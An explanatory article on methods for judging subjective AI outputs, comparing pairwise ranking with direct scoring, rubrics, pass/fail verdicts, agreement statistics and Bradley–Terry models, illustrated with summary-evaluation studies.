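# Pairwise ranking and direct scoring for judging subjective AI outputs such as summaries

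## Comparing outputs and scoring them one at a time

Pairwise ranking and direct scoring are the two common ways of judging an AI output that has no answer key, such as a summary or an email. In pairwise ranking, a judge sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better, and many such comparisons are combined into a ranking. In direct scoring, the judge looks at one output at a time and gives it a number, a grade or a pass/fail verdict. The judge may be a person (a rater) or a language model (an AI judge). In both methods, the judge works from a criterion, which is a statement of what to look for. A criterion can be as short as one sentence, or it can be expanded into a rubric, a written set of criteria with levels or points that determine a score. Both methods are older than language models, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers in education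 and psychology had long studied them. Evaluators who favour comparison for summaries argue that people can often see which of two summaries is better without being able to say what a good summary is.

### Four summaries of one article

An example from Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, puts the two methods side by side. EvalAssist is an IBM Research tool in which users write a criterion, pass it to an AI judge and check the results against their own expectations; its makers also ran a study of practitioners with it. The article in the example reports the auction of a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind*. There are four machine-written summaries:

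- Summary 1 describes the jacket and skirt and mentions that the colour has faded, but omits the price and names neither the actress nor the film.
- Summary 2 has the actress, the film, the price of $137,000, the place of the auction and the scenes in which the dress appears.
- Summary 3 is garbled. According to one of its sentences, "the wind" fetched $137,000.
- Summary 4 has the actress, the film, the price and the scenes, but not the auction house or the place.

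When asked for a yes/no verdict on each summary, the AI judge answered "No" four times. The user had expected a "Yes" for summary 2, but the judge criticized it for copying the article's opening paragraphs and including needless detail.

The user also had the judge compare the summaries in pairs. Four summaries make six pairs, and each summary appears in three. Its win rate is the share of those three comparisons that it wins.

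| Summary | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Win rate | Verdict when scored | Verdict the user expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | lost | won | lost | 1 of 3 = 33% | No | No |
| 2 | won | – | won | won | 3 of 3 = 100% | No | Yes |
| 3 | lost | lost | – | lost | 0 of 3 = 0% | No | No |
| 4 | won | lost | won | – | 2 of 3 = 67% | No | No |

The resulting order (2, 4, 1, 3) was exactly the one the user expected.

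The user learns from the four verdicts that no summary met the judge's standard, and gets a reason for each, but this doesn't help someone who has to pick one. The ranking shows which summary to pick, but not whether it is fit to publish. Its percentages are shares of comparisons won, not marks out of a hundred. Any four outputs that a judge orders consistently and without ties will have win rates of 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%, whether all four are excellent or all four are useless. Win rates also depend on which outputs are compared. If a fifth summary were added and beat summary 2, summary 2's win rate would fall to 75% even though its text hadn't changed.

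The two results do not contradict each other, since the best of four summaries can still fall short. What the user and the judge disagreed about was the height of the bar, which a ranking never tests. (This is one article and one set of expectations, and the figures are there to show the tool's screens. It illustrates the difference between the methods and is no evidence for either.)

### Forms of direct scoring

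The simplest direct score is a pass/fail verdict, while a scale allows more grades. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the source of EvalAssist's summaries, raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the facts of the article, fluency and relevance. A scale can also include descriptions of its levels. In the guidelines of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a 5 for informativeness requires all the major points and key details, with no omission that would change the reader's understanding.

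Scores on a scale also rank outputs, unless the scores tie, which they often do. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score the two answers in each pair separately on a nine-point scale and took the most likely score for each answer. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of the pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%.

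A checklist splits the criterion into yes/no questions. Under the default rule in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an output passes only if every answer is "Yes", so a summary that meets nine checks out of ten fails, as does one that meets none. A weighted rubric is less strict because it adds up points. The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used award points for structure, style and substance and subtract them for invented facts or irrelevant material. *PLawBench* (2026), another legal benchmark, reports the points an answer earns on each item as a share of that item's maximum, which it calls a scoring rate. Whoever sets the weights decides how far strength in one place can make up for a fault in another, so a summary with the wrong auction price might still beat a dull, accurate one.

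### Forms of comparison

In a forced choice, the judge must name a winner even if two summaries are equally good. EvalAssist uses this method. The AI judge first writes a short assessment, then the software checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the first response or the second as its answer. Other protocols allow a tie. *PublicAgent* (2025) counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, separately for each criterion.

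A tie doesn't show whether both outputs are good or both are bad. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, therefore let readers answer "neither" when neither summary met their needs, which adds an absolute judgment to the comparison. Of their 140 sessions, 15 ended without an overall winner.

The evaluator also has to decide which outputs to compare. Comparing all pairs of *n* outputs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 190 for twenty. If the evaluator instead compares every system's output with that of one fixed baseline system, twenty systems need only twenty comparisons per article. A system's win rate is then the share of articles on which it beats the baseline, and the evaluator can use win rates to rank, at least roughly, two systems that were never compared directly.

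Cachola and colleagues used a knockout tournament instead, with two first-round matches and a final, which cut the comparisons needed for four summaries from six to three. But a knockout can misrank summaries. In the dress example, if summary 2 had met summary 4 in the first round, summary 1 would have reached the final and finished second, although summary 4 beats it.

In a hybrid of the two methods, which Wang and colleagues call pairwise scoring, the judge sees both outputs in one prompt but gives each a number.

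### Two choices, four combinations

A judge can compare outputs or score them one at a time, and either method can use a sentence or a rubric as its criterion. For the quality of a summary, the prompts might read as follows.

| | One-sentence criterion | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | Read the article and summaries A and B. Which would better serve a reader who has no time for the article? Answer A or B. | Read the article and summaries A and B. Give each up to 5 points for covering the main event and its outcome, up to 3 for making only claims the article supports, and up to 2 for reading smoothly. Answer with the summary that earns more points. |
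| **Direct scoring** | Read the article and the summary. How well would it serve a reader who has no time for the article? Answer from 1 (badly) to 5 (very well). | Read the article and the summary. Give it up to 5 points for covering the main event and its outcome, up to 3 for making only claims the article supports, and up to 2 for reading smoothly. Answer with the total. |

The choice between comparing and scoring is easy to confuse with the choice of how detailed the criteria should be, because studies often change both at once. EvalAssist's form for comparison asks for one sentence, while its form for scoring asks for a question and a set of answer options. Yang and colleagues compared lawyers' overall preferences with scores from detailed rubrics. If comparison does better in a design like that, the result alone doesn't show whether the reason was seeing two outputs together or not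 using a rubric.

To separate the effect of comparing outputs from the effect of using a rubric, a study has to keep one fixed while varying the other. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) goes partway by using the same structure of criteria both for a score from 1 to 5 and for a choice between A and B. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a test on US exams in which a pairwise judge that had the rubric matched ordinary rubric grading. Evidence that rubrics miss something is therefore not an argument against scoring, which can use a one-sentence instruction instead. Comparison can also use written criteria, so evidence that it works well is not a reason to leave them out.

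### Measuring a judge when there is no true score

There is no true quality score for a summary that could show which method is more accurate. Yang and colleagues argue that each method is itself a definition of quality, so neither can serve as the standard for the other. The value of a summary also depends on who reads it. In an example from Cachola and colleagues, a biomedical researcher wants the methods and statistics of a vaccine paper, while a family doctor wants the guidance for patients. They could disagree about a summary without either being wrong. Evaluators often pool several people's ratings into one "gold label" and treat it as correct, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that for many items more than one rating is reasonable and no gold label exists.

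The *SummEval* ratings support this. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores of their three experts and those of their crowd workers for each summary, and the correlation between the two groups' averages was close to zero. Human-written summaries don't provide a standard either. The experts gave the reference summaries that came with the articles 3.26 out of 5 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. Many of these references were bullet points strung together. Summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the article scored higher, at 4.16 and 4.14. EvalAssist's AI judge marked down summary 2 for copying the opening in this way.

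Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They check whether judges agree with each other, whether judgments track an outside indicator such as exam marks, or whether a judge can detect quality differences that the researchers built into the outputs. Most of these tests use one of two kinds of statistic.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orders match. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a second judge swapped the top two dress summaries and ranked them 4, 2, 1, 3. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each output:

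1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Kendall's coefficient is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Here, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient is undefined for the four "No" verdicts because identical verdicts have no order.

Chance-corrected agreement measures how often judges give the same answer beyond what luck would produce. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, explain the need for it with a case in which one of two labels applies 95% of the time. Two raters who hand out labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing. The usual correction is

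(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the dress example, the user and the AI judge agreed on three of the four summaries (75%). A judge that rejected every summary without reading it would have matched this score, because the AI judge answered "No" every time. The user expected "No" for three of the four, so the agreement expected by chance is also 75%, and the corrected figure is zero.

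A widely used measure of this kind is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with several raters and missing ratings and can count small differences on a scale as less serious than large ones. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) applies the customary thresholds of 0.667 for moderate and 0.8 for strong agreement. Correcting for chance can change the result considerably. For human preferences between chatbot conversations, Haldar and Hockenmaier found a raw agreement of 0.827 but an alpha of 0.478. Among the *SummEval* experts, alpha was 0.798 for factual consistency but only 0.398 for relevance, where raters have to decide what matters in an article.

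High agreement does not prove good judgment. In *SummEval*, the experts' overall agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 only after a second round in which they revisited their disagreements and could see each other's scores. Judges can also agree because the same irrelevant feature sways them all.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt or on the screen. The standard check is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. If the same output wins both times, position did not decide the result. If the winner changes, *Open Rubric System* (2026) records a tie. One changed verdict is weak evidence of bias, since AI judges sometimes change their answer even when the prompt stays the same. A tendency to favour the first or second position across many pairs is much stronger evidence.

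Direct scoring is also prone to position bias, even though the judge sees only one output. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the five score options in a rubric so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time. On *SummEval* summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, and GPT-OSS-120B picked the positions almost equally often. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

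## Why a sentence is easier to write than a rubric

Both methods need someone to write a criterion. If people can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to define a good one, the criterion should be easier to write for pairwise ranking than for direct scoring. Ashktorab and colleagues' EvalAssist study shows whether professional model evaluators agree.

### What fifteen practitioners preferred

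The participants were 15 IBM employees, mostly engineers and researchers, who had evaluated models before. They judged summaries of a news article using only their own preference, and judged how inclusive several invitations to an office Christmas party were. They also checked whether a chatbot's answers about company policy, such as paying for an upgrade to business class, stuck to the policy document. Everyone did each task twice, once by comparison and once by scoring, in an order that varied between participants. Each time, they wrote a criterion, ran the AI judge and revised it until they were satisfied with the results.

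At the end, seven participants preferred direct scoring, four preferred comparison and four said it depends. Their reasons are more informative than these counts. Eleven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 4 more than half the time, so the result is not evidence that practitioners in general lean towards scoring.

A software engineer preferred comparison because putting the whole criterion into one sentence was easier than thinking about rubrics. An AI engineer agreed, particularly for summarisation, where "goodness" is "very abstract and can be broad". But a research intern felt that scoring gave more control over the outcome. A software developer pointed out that even bad outputs can be ranked, so a ranking doesn't help in judging the model. Another AI engineer noted that several rankings can all be correct. A technical architect had no fixed preference, and would use scoring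 for compliance checks and comparison when only the best output matters.

These answers are compatible because the people who chose comparison were talking mostly about writing the criterion, and those who chose scoring mostly about using the results. EvalAssist uses a sentence for comparison and a rubric for scoring, so the software engineer's reason also reflects that difference. That reason supports short criteria at least as much as it supports comparison.

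Participants ran the judge significantly less often when comparing than when scoring, by 0.72 runs per task. With 131 runs logged over 90 sessions (15 people, three tasks, two methods), that works out to about 1.1 runs per task with comparison and 1.8 with scoring, so people who compared nearly always stopped after the first run. These counts fit three explanations. Ashktorab and colleagues think the extra runs show engagement and a sense of control. People may also have rerun the judge because the scoring form has more parts to get wrong. One participant cut the options "Absolutely, Somewhat, No" down to "Yes, No", while another replaced "Yes, No" with "Excellent, Good, Average, Poor". A third possibility is that a ranking of a few outputs gives people little to object to.

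Participants rated the judge's explanations as more helpful with direct scoring than with pairwise comparison, by 0.73 points on a five-point scale. The screen layout may explain this difference. Each explanation appeared next to its verdict in direct scoring, but in pairwise comparison participants had to click on a result and read through several explanations, and some never noticed them.

Mental load did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.10). If a sentence is much easier to write than a rubric, some difference would be expected, though 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Participants found summarisation 0.78 points more demanding than the policy questions. Trust in the judge was about the same for both methods. The paper concludes that people and the AI judge agreed more when scoring, but its results section reports only a marginal difference between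 tasks and no such effect of method.

All the participants worked for one company, and some had used EvalAssist before. Apart from the run counts, most of the findings are self-reports. The judges were open models from 2023 and 2024 (versions of Llama 3, Mixtral and Prometheus), which are far weaker than current ones. Participants probably made some of their revisions to work around the judges' misreadings. One data scientist complained that rewording didn't fix the judge's shortcomings, however much they tried.

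### What the author of a rubric has to decide

The engineer's point is easy to check by trying to write a rubric for summaries. The author has to choose the dimensions and describe the levels of each, so that a judge can tell a 1 from a 2. Then come the weights, and some rule for an output that is excellent in one respect and seriously flawed in another. All of this has to work for articles and summaries that the author hasn't seen yet. Here is a short attempt, with a maximum of 10 points:

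| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Omits the main event | Gives the main event but omits an important detail | Gives the main event and every important detail | 2 |
| Accuracy | Several errors | One error | No errors | 2 |
| Brevity | Over 30% of the article's length | 20–30% | Under 20% | 1 |

Suppose the article reports that a pharmacy chain is recalling a blood pressure medicine because some bottles contain tablets of the wrong strength. It gives the affected batch number and explains how to get a refund. Summary X is short and complete but has the wrong batch number. Summary Y is correct but a little longer and leaves out the refund.

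X: 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 8

Y: 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7

X wins, although a patient who relies on it will look for the wrong bottles. The rubric's author could add a rule that any wrong number means 0 for accuracy, which would drop X to 6 and make Y win. But under the same rule, a summary of a marathon report would get 0 for accuracy if it put the crowd at 40,000 instead of 45,000. The author could limit the rule to errors that would mislead a reader who acts on them. The judge would then have to work out what readers will do with each article, which is close to the overall judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace.

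The other rows have similar problems. "Every important detail" means different things to different readers. A limit of 20% allows a 60-word summary of a 300-word news item and a 2,000-word summary of a 10,000-word report.

Participants in the EvalAssist study had the same difficulty. One asked for a summary about 20% as long as the article. Another asked for a description of the dress with the price and date, a criterion that works only for that article. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people throughout the study kept making their criteria more specific, until the criteria fit the example on the screen but would have failed on the next one.

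A judge who compares X with Y only has to decide whether a wrong batch number is worse than a missing refund and a few extra words. No one has to define the boundary between a score of 1 and a score of 2. The judge has to weigh one dimension against another only because each summary is better in some respect. A third summary that was correct, complete and short would beat both, whatever the weights.

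A one-sentence score also avoids much of this work, however. The table shows who makes each decision.

| Decision | Rubric score | One-sentence score | One-sentence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dimensions count | Author | Judge | Judge |
| Where one level ends and the next begins | Author | Judge | Nobody |
| How much each dimension weighs | Author | Judge | Judge, if each output is better in some respect |
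| What to do in an unforeseen case | Author, by revising the rubric | Judge | Judge |

Replacing the rubric with a sentence saves most of the effort. Pairwise comparison also removes the need to define boundaries between score levels, but it doesn't establish how good any output is in absolute terms.

### What teachers found when they graded with preset criteria

University teachers had these problems with rubrics long before language models. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) contrasts two ways of marking essays and other open-ended work. In analytic grading, the teacher judges each listed criterion separately and combines the results by a rule. In holistic grading, the teacher forms one overall judgment and places it on the grading scale. Both are forms of direct scoring, so the argument is about rubrics, not pairwise ranking.

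Sadler first objects that any list of criteria is a small sample. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had collected more than 50 from published lists and the collection was still incomplete. Some qualities can't be listed because nobody has found words for them. Sadler proposes that a list is sufficient only if no one can find an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or a mediocre work that does well on all of them.

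Sadler reports that when experienced markers' overall impression of a work doesn't match its rubric total, they usually trust the impression. Many then adjust the scores on individual criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. A 1963 study that Sadler quotes described beginners who decided the total first and then divided the points among the criteria. These markers use the rubric scores to report an overall judgment they reached without the rubric.

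Criteria that seem distinct when written down can also overlap when applied. The wrong batch number in summary X is an error, but a strict judge might also count it as an omission, since X leaves out an important detail, the real batch number, and take off points twice. A marker sometimes notices a quality that is decisive for one essay but isn't on the list. The marker can't count it, because students were promised that only the listed criteria would matter. An evaluator of AI summaries has made no such promise and can add the criterion, but then has to rescore the earlier outputs.

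Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, which show that these things happen but not how often. Sadler also acknowledges that holistic grading has faults. Markers become more lenient or severe as they work through a pile, a run of excellent essays lowers the grade of the average one that follows, and knowing the student affects the grade. Sadler sees little reason to think that the smaller judgments in a rubric avoid these effects.

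### Adding up the points

Most rubrics turn the scores on separate dimensions into a total with a weighted sum:

*Q* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the score on the first dimension, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on. An extra point on any dimension raises the total by that dimension's weight, regardless of the other scores. This is often wrong for summaries. Take the sentence "This article is about a medicine." It contains no errors and is very short, so the draft rubric gives it 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 points, only one fewer than the useful summary Y. Accuracy and brevity matter only if the summary tells the reader what happened. Statisticians call it an interaction when the value of one dimension depends on the level of another. A weighted sum has no term for interactions, and changing the weights doesn't create one. Sadler notes that six criteria allow 15 interactions between pairs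 and more than 40 among larger groups.

Adding up the scores can also give very different outputs the same total. Of the 27 combinations of scores the draft rubric allows, only one adds up to 10, but five add up to 6. Those five include the scores for the empty sentence about a medicine and for a complete, short summary with several errors. Sadler suggests that markers often agree on the total but disagree about the criteria partly because more combinations produce middling totals.

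Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*, make the same objection to rubrics for creative writing and try multiplication instead. Their test has models fill gaps in a story, where each gap comes with a constraint, such as explaining why the hero behaves oddly. The score is

(how well the answer meets the constraint) × (1 + how surprising it is)

An answer that ignores the constraint therefore gets zero, however surprising it is. This solves the problem of the empty but accurate sentence, but it doesn't help if judges disagree about the scores that go into the formula. The AI judges did disagree here, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.27. Alpha hardly changed when Zou and Xu reduced the scale from six levels to three.

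In *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), the same two researchers go further and argue that a weighted sum assumes the dimensions are independent of each other. That claim is too strong. Even if coverage and accuracy always rose and fell together, the sum would still be right as long as a point for accuracy was always worth the same. The researchers also report that their attempt to break literary judgment into a tree of sub-criteria failed, though this is one team's experience with fiction.

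The objection applies to adding scores, but a rubric can combine them in other ways. Its author could decide that a summary with 0 for coverage gets 0 overall. Sadler describes two general rules of this kind. One requires a minimum level on every criterion, and the other accepts a high enough level on a single criterion. But the rubric's author has to foresee the need for each such rule.

It is also unclear how much a plain sum loses in practice. Sadler cites research on expert decisions in which simple formulas sometimes matched or beat the experts, and equal or even random weights did only slightly worse than carefully calculated ones. Sadler doubts that this carries over to grading, because a grade, unlike a forecast, can't be checked against a later outcome. Summaries have no such outcome either, so nobody can show whether the interactions a sum leaves out are large or small.

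### Criteria that change during grading

Another difficulty is that a rubric's author often doesn't know exactly what a good output is until they have read some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they change those criteria as they grade.

They observed it in nine practitioners trying out EvalGen, a tool that turns a user's criteria into automatic checks and selects those that best match the user's own grades. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants graded its answers as good or bad and had up to 40 minutes to develop a set of checks.

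Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require this only of most items. One of the two also admitted, twice, to marking an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

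In the clearest case, all the participants had a criterion against hashtags but meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched the answer for "#". This matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out what the criterion should be only after grading several answers, and a third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

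Looking at examples before choosing criteria helps, but the criteria still drift. The two participants who graded some answers first found this very useful, but they also kept refining their criteria afterward. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, and a new model or prompt brings new outputs. Their study can't confirm this because the sessions were short and only three participants went back to revise their checks.

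Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) also found drift in *Who's Keeping Score?*. They watched 12 people who had experience with AI judges refine the scoring of essays, CVs, products or emergency patients. The participants worked out their criteria gradually as they read, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" These sessions were also short, and participants worked on the task for 25 minutes.

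In response, Chopra and colleagues built Attune, a tool that reverses the usual order. It compares the items with each other, turns the results into scores, and then derives written criteria and rules that the user can inspect and edit. One of their examples shows why comparing might help. GPT-4.1 had given the highest severity score, 4 out of 4, to both a child with no pulse and a child who was breathing and making eye contact. Clinicians gave the second child a 2. The researchers report that Attune scored more accurately than ordinary prompts on three datasets. Eight experts who tried it were quick to trust the criteria it derived, but that doesn't show the criteria were right.

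One-sentence criteria also drift. Two people changed their minds about the criterion "Everything the model picked out is a proper noun" within the hour. When a level description in a rubric no longer fits, its author notices, rewrites it and has to grade the earlier outputs again. But the question "Which summary is better?" never needs rewriting, even if a rater favours the more complete summary in the morning and the shorter one in the afternoon. The question is easy to write partly because its wording doesn't show such changes.

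### Leaving the definition to the judge

Some EvalAssist participants wrote only "Which is the best summary?" and relied on the AI judge to determine what "best" meant. Others had quite specific ideas of what made a summary good, such as sticking to the facts, covering the key points, having flawless grammar, or being about a fifth of the article's length. The short question is compatible with all of these criteria, so it leaves the choice between them to the judge.

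Participants disagreed about what made the Christmas invitations inclusive. For some, an inclusive email mentioned Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali as well as Christmas, while for others it mentioned no particular culture. One participant thought of money and wanted presents limited to $40 or less. The question "Which email is most inclusive?" doesn't specify which meaning the judge should use, so an invitation that lists every holiday could win or lose. The data scientist who had given up on rewording also complained, after comparing the emails, that the model had its own opinions about how to evaluate and "didn't enforce my criteria".

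A sentence can also hide a misunderstanding of the method. In the comparison condition, one participant told the judge to review each summary independently of the others, although the method depends on comparing them. In other sessions, Ashktorab and colleagues saw users change the result they had expected after reading the judge's explanation. Agreement between user and judge at the end therefore doesn't show that the judge is applying the user's definition, because the user may have adopted the judge's.

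An open question is sometimes the right one. If a publisher wants to know which summaries its readers prefer, it is trying to measure the readers' own idea of quality, and a rubric would interfere with that. An open question causes problems when the evaluator has a particular standard in mind but doesn't state it.

A written standard provides the control the research intern valued in scoring, but only if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that comes with criteria for grading health advice. It kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the criterion, for example from requiring something to forbidding it. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict every time. Gemma did so in only 16.8% of the pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and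 some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but faults would have to be very common to explain such low figures.

### The case for pass/fail verdicts

Another way to avoid the difficulty of writing scales and rubrics is to keep scoring but use only pass or fail. The consultant Hamel Husain argues for this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an October 2024 guide on hamel.dev that draws on work with more than 30 companies. He advises teams to find the one person whose judgment matters most for the product, such as a lawyer for a legal assistant. This expert reads each output, passes or fails it based only on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining why.

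Husain objects to scales mainly because nobody knows what to do with a 3 or a 4. A fail comes with a reason and points to something to fix. Having to choose pass or fail also forces the expert to decide what matters, and the critique records that decision. Critiques leave room for nuance too, because the expert can pass an output and still list several weaknesses. The expert can start without a finished definition of quality, because the definition emerges from the critiques. The critiques then go into the AI judge's prompt as examples, so they should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand.

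hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) says that raters on a five-point scale often choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that they disagree on what separates a 3 from a 4. To track gradual progress, it recommends counting how many of several yes/no checks an answer passes, such as whether it contains each of five expected facts.

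Husain says that the many managers who want scores on, say, eight dimensions because their product is complex are guessing. In the data from these companies, he reports, such scores tended not to correlate with the experts' verdicts. Teams can add more dimensions once the critiques have shown which ones matter.

The guide's main example is Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries. After three rounds of revising the prompt, the AI judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, on more than 90% of queries. About half of the queries were bad, so guessing at the same rate would have produced 50% agreement, and the chance-corrected figure is about (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. While reading the judge's critiques, Carter noticed that some of the expert verdicts on unusual cases had been inconsistent. Criteria drift is useful here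 because the procedure allows for it and includes recording the result.

The question "Did the AI achieve the desired outcome?" is as short as "Which summary is better?" and needs no weights or list of dimensions, which seriously challenges the idea that comparison is the easy option. It also avoids the software developer's objection to rankings, because if all the outputs are bad, they all fail.

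A pass/fail judgment still requires a line between pass and fail, which can be hard to place. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking for confirmation. The response passes, although the expert calls the missing confirmation a "critical oversight". In another, a customer can't log in and the assistant suggests resetting the password. That response fails, partly for lack of empathy. A different expert could reverse both verdicts. Husain recommends relying on one expert, which makes the verdicts more consistent but doesn't show that the line is in the right place.

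Pass/fail verdicts also discard differences among the outputs that pass and among those that fail. If an improved model turns poor summaries into mediocre ones that still fail, its pass rate doesn't change. Husain says that scales need larger samples to detect a difference between systems, which is true if raters use the middle of the scale carelessly. If they use the scale consistently, each rating carries more information, so fewer outputs are needed. Separate yes/no checks recover some of the lost detail when quality consists of things one can count, like the facts in a summary, but they are less useful for judging how well it reads.

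In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Eugene Yan, whose work Husain recommends, advises pass/fail labels for objective questions, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and comparisons with ties allowed for subjective ones, such as which of two summaries is more concise. Following this advice, an evaluator would first give each recall summary a pass/fail check on the batch number, which X fails, and then compare only the summaries that passed.

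## What a comparison measures and what a score measures

Whether pairwise ranking or direct scoring gives better judgments depends partly on noise, the random variation in a judge's answers from one occasion to the next. Psychologists and statisticians have modeled noisy comparisons since the 1920s. Their models show why comparing can be more accurate than scoring, and what cannot be learned from comparisons.

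### From wins to qualities

People who compare the same two things twice sometimes change their answer. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a model of this for anything from lifted weights to handwriting samples. In the model, each output has a latent quality, a number that nobody can observe directly. A judge who looks at the output forms an impression of it, and over many looks these impressions scatter around the latent quality in a bell curve. The judge picks whichever output makes the better impression at that moment. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the latent qualities of summaries 1 and 2, then

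P(1 beats 2) = Φ((*q*₁ − *q*₂) / σ)

The function Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability: Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. The comparison noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much impressions of each summary vary, and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions in the same comparison. The most popular version of the model assumes σ is the same for every pair.

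Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. It gives each output a positive strength, π, and predicts

P(1 beats 2) = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

An output with three times the strength of another therefore beats it 75% of the time. If latent quality is the natural logarithm of strength, the same formula becomes

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q*₁ − *q*₂))

so only the difference between the two qualities matters, as in Thurstone's model. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the first version, which was for chess players, and notes that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models give very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest model of its kind by an explicit measure of simplicity. It is still an active subject, and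 Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its theory for very large sets of objects and comparisons.

In a taste test in Bradley's paper, tasters made 372 comparisons between four versions of a product, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The strengths that make the results most probable are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14 for versions 1 to 4. The model therefore predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 in 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.14) = 62% of comparisons. This is plausible, because version 3 did better than version 4 against both of the others. Version 3 beat version 1 in 72% of comparisons and version 2 in 27%, while version 4 beat them in 60% and 19%.

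Latent qualities have no natural unit. If one summary beats another 76% of the time, the gap in quality between them is 0.71 in Thurstone's model with σ set to 1, and 1.15 in the Bradley–Terry model. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, liken such scales to Fahrenheit and Celsius.

A win share reflects noise as well as the gap in quality. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes a case in which specimen B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, although one gap in quality is one and a half times the other. The win shares match because impressions scatter more in the pair with the larger gap. A model with the same σ for every pair would give two equal gaps.

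### The missing zero

Suppose three summaries have Bradley–Terry qualities of 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time. These predictions would be the same if the qualities were 12, 11 and 10, or −8, −9 and −10, because they depend only on the differences between qualities. So no number of comparisons among these three summaries could show whether any of them is good enough to publish. The usual convention is to set the average quality, or the quality of one chosen output, to zero. A quality of 1.5 then means only that an output is well above that reference point.

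An anchor, an output whose absolute quality the evaluator already knows, can supply the missing level. Suppose an editor decides that a particular summary of the article about the recalled medicine is only just good enough. The evaluator adds it to the comparisons and sets its quality to zero, so any summary with a quality above zero is good enough. A new summary that beats the anchor 76% of the time has a quality of ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15 and is good enough, while one that wins only 30% of the time has a quality of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and is not good enough.

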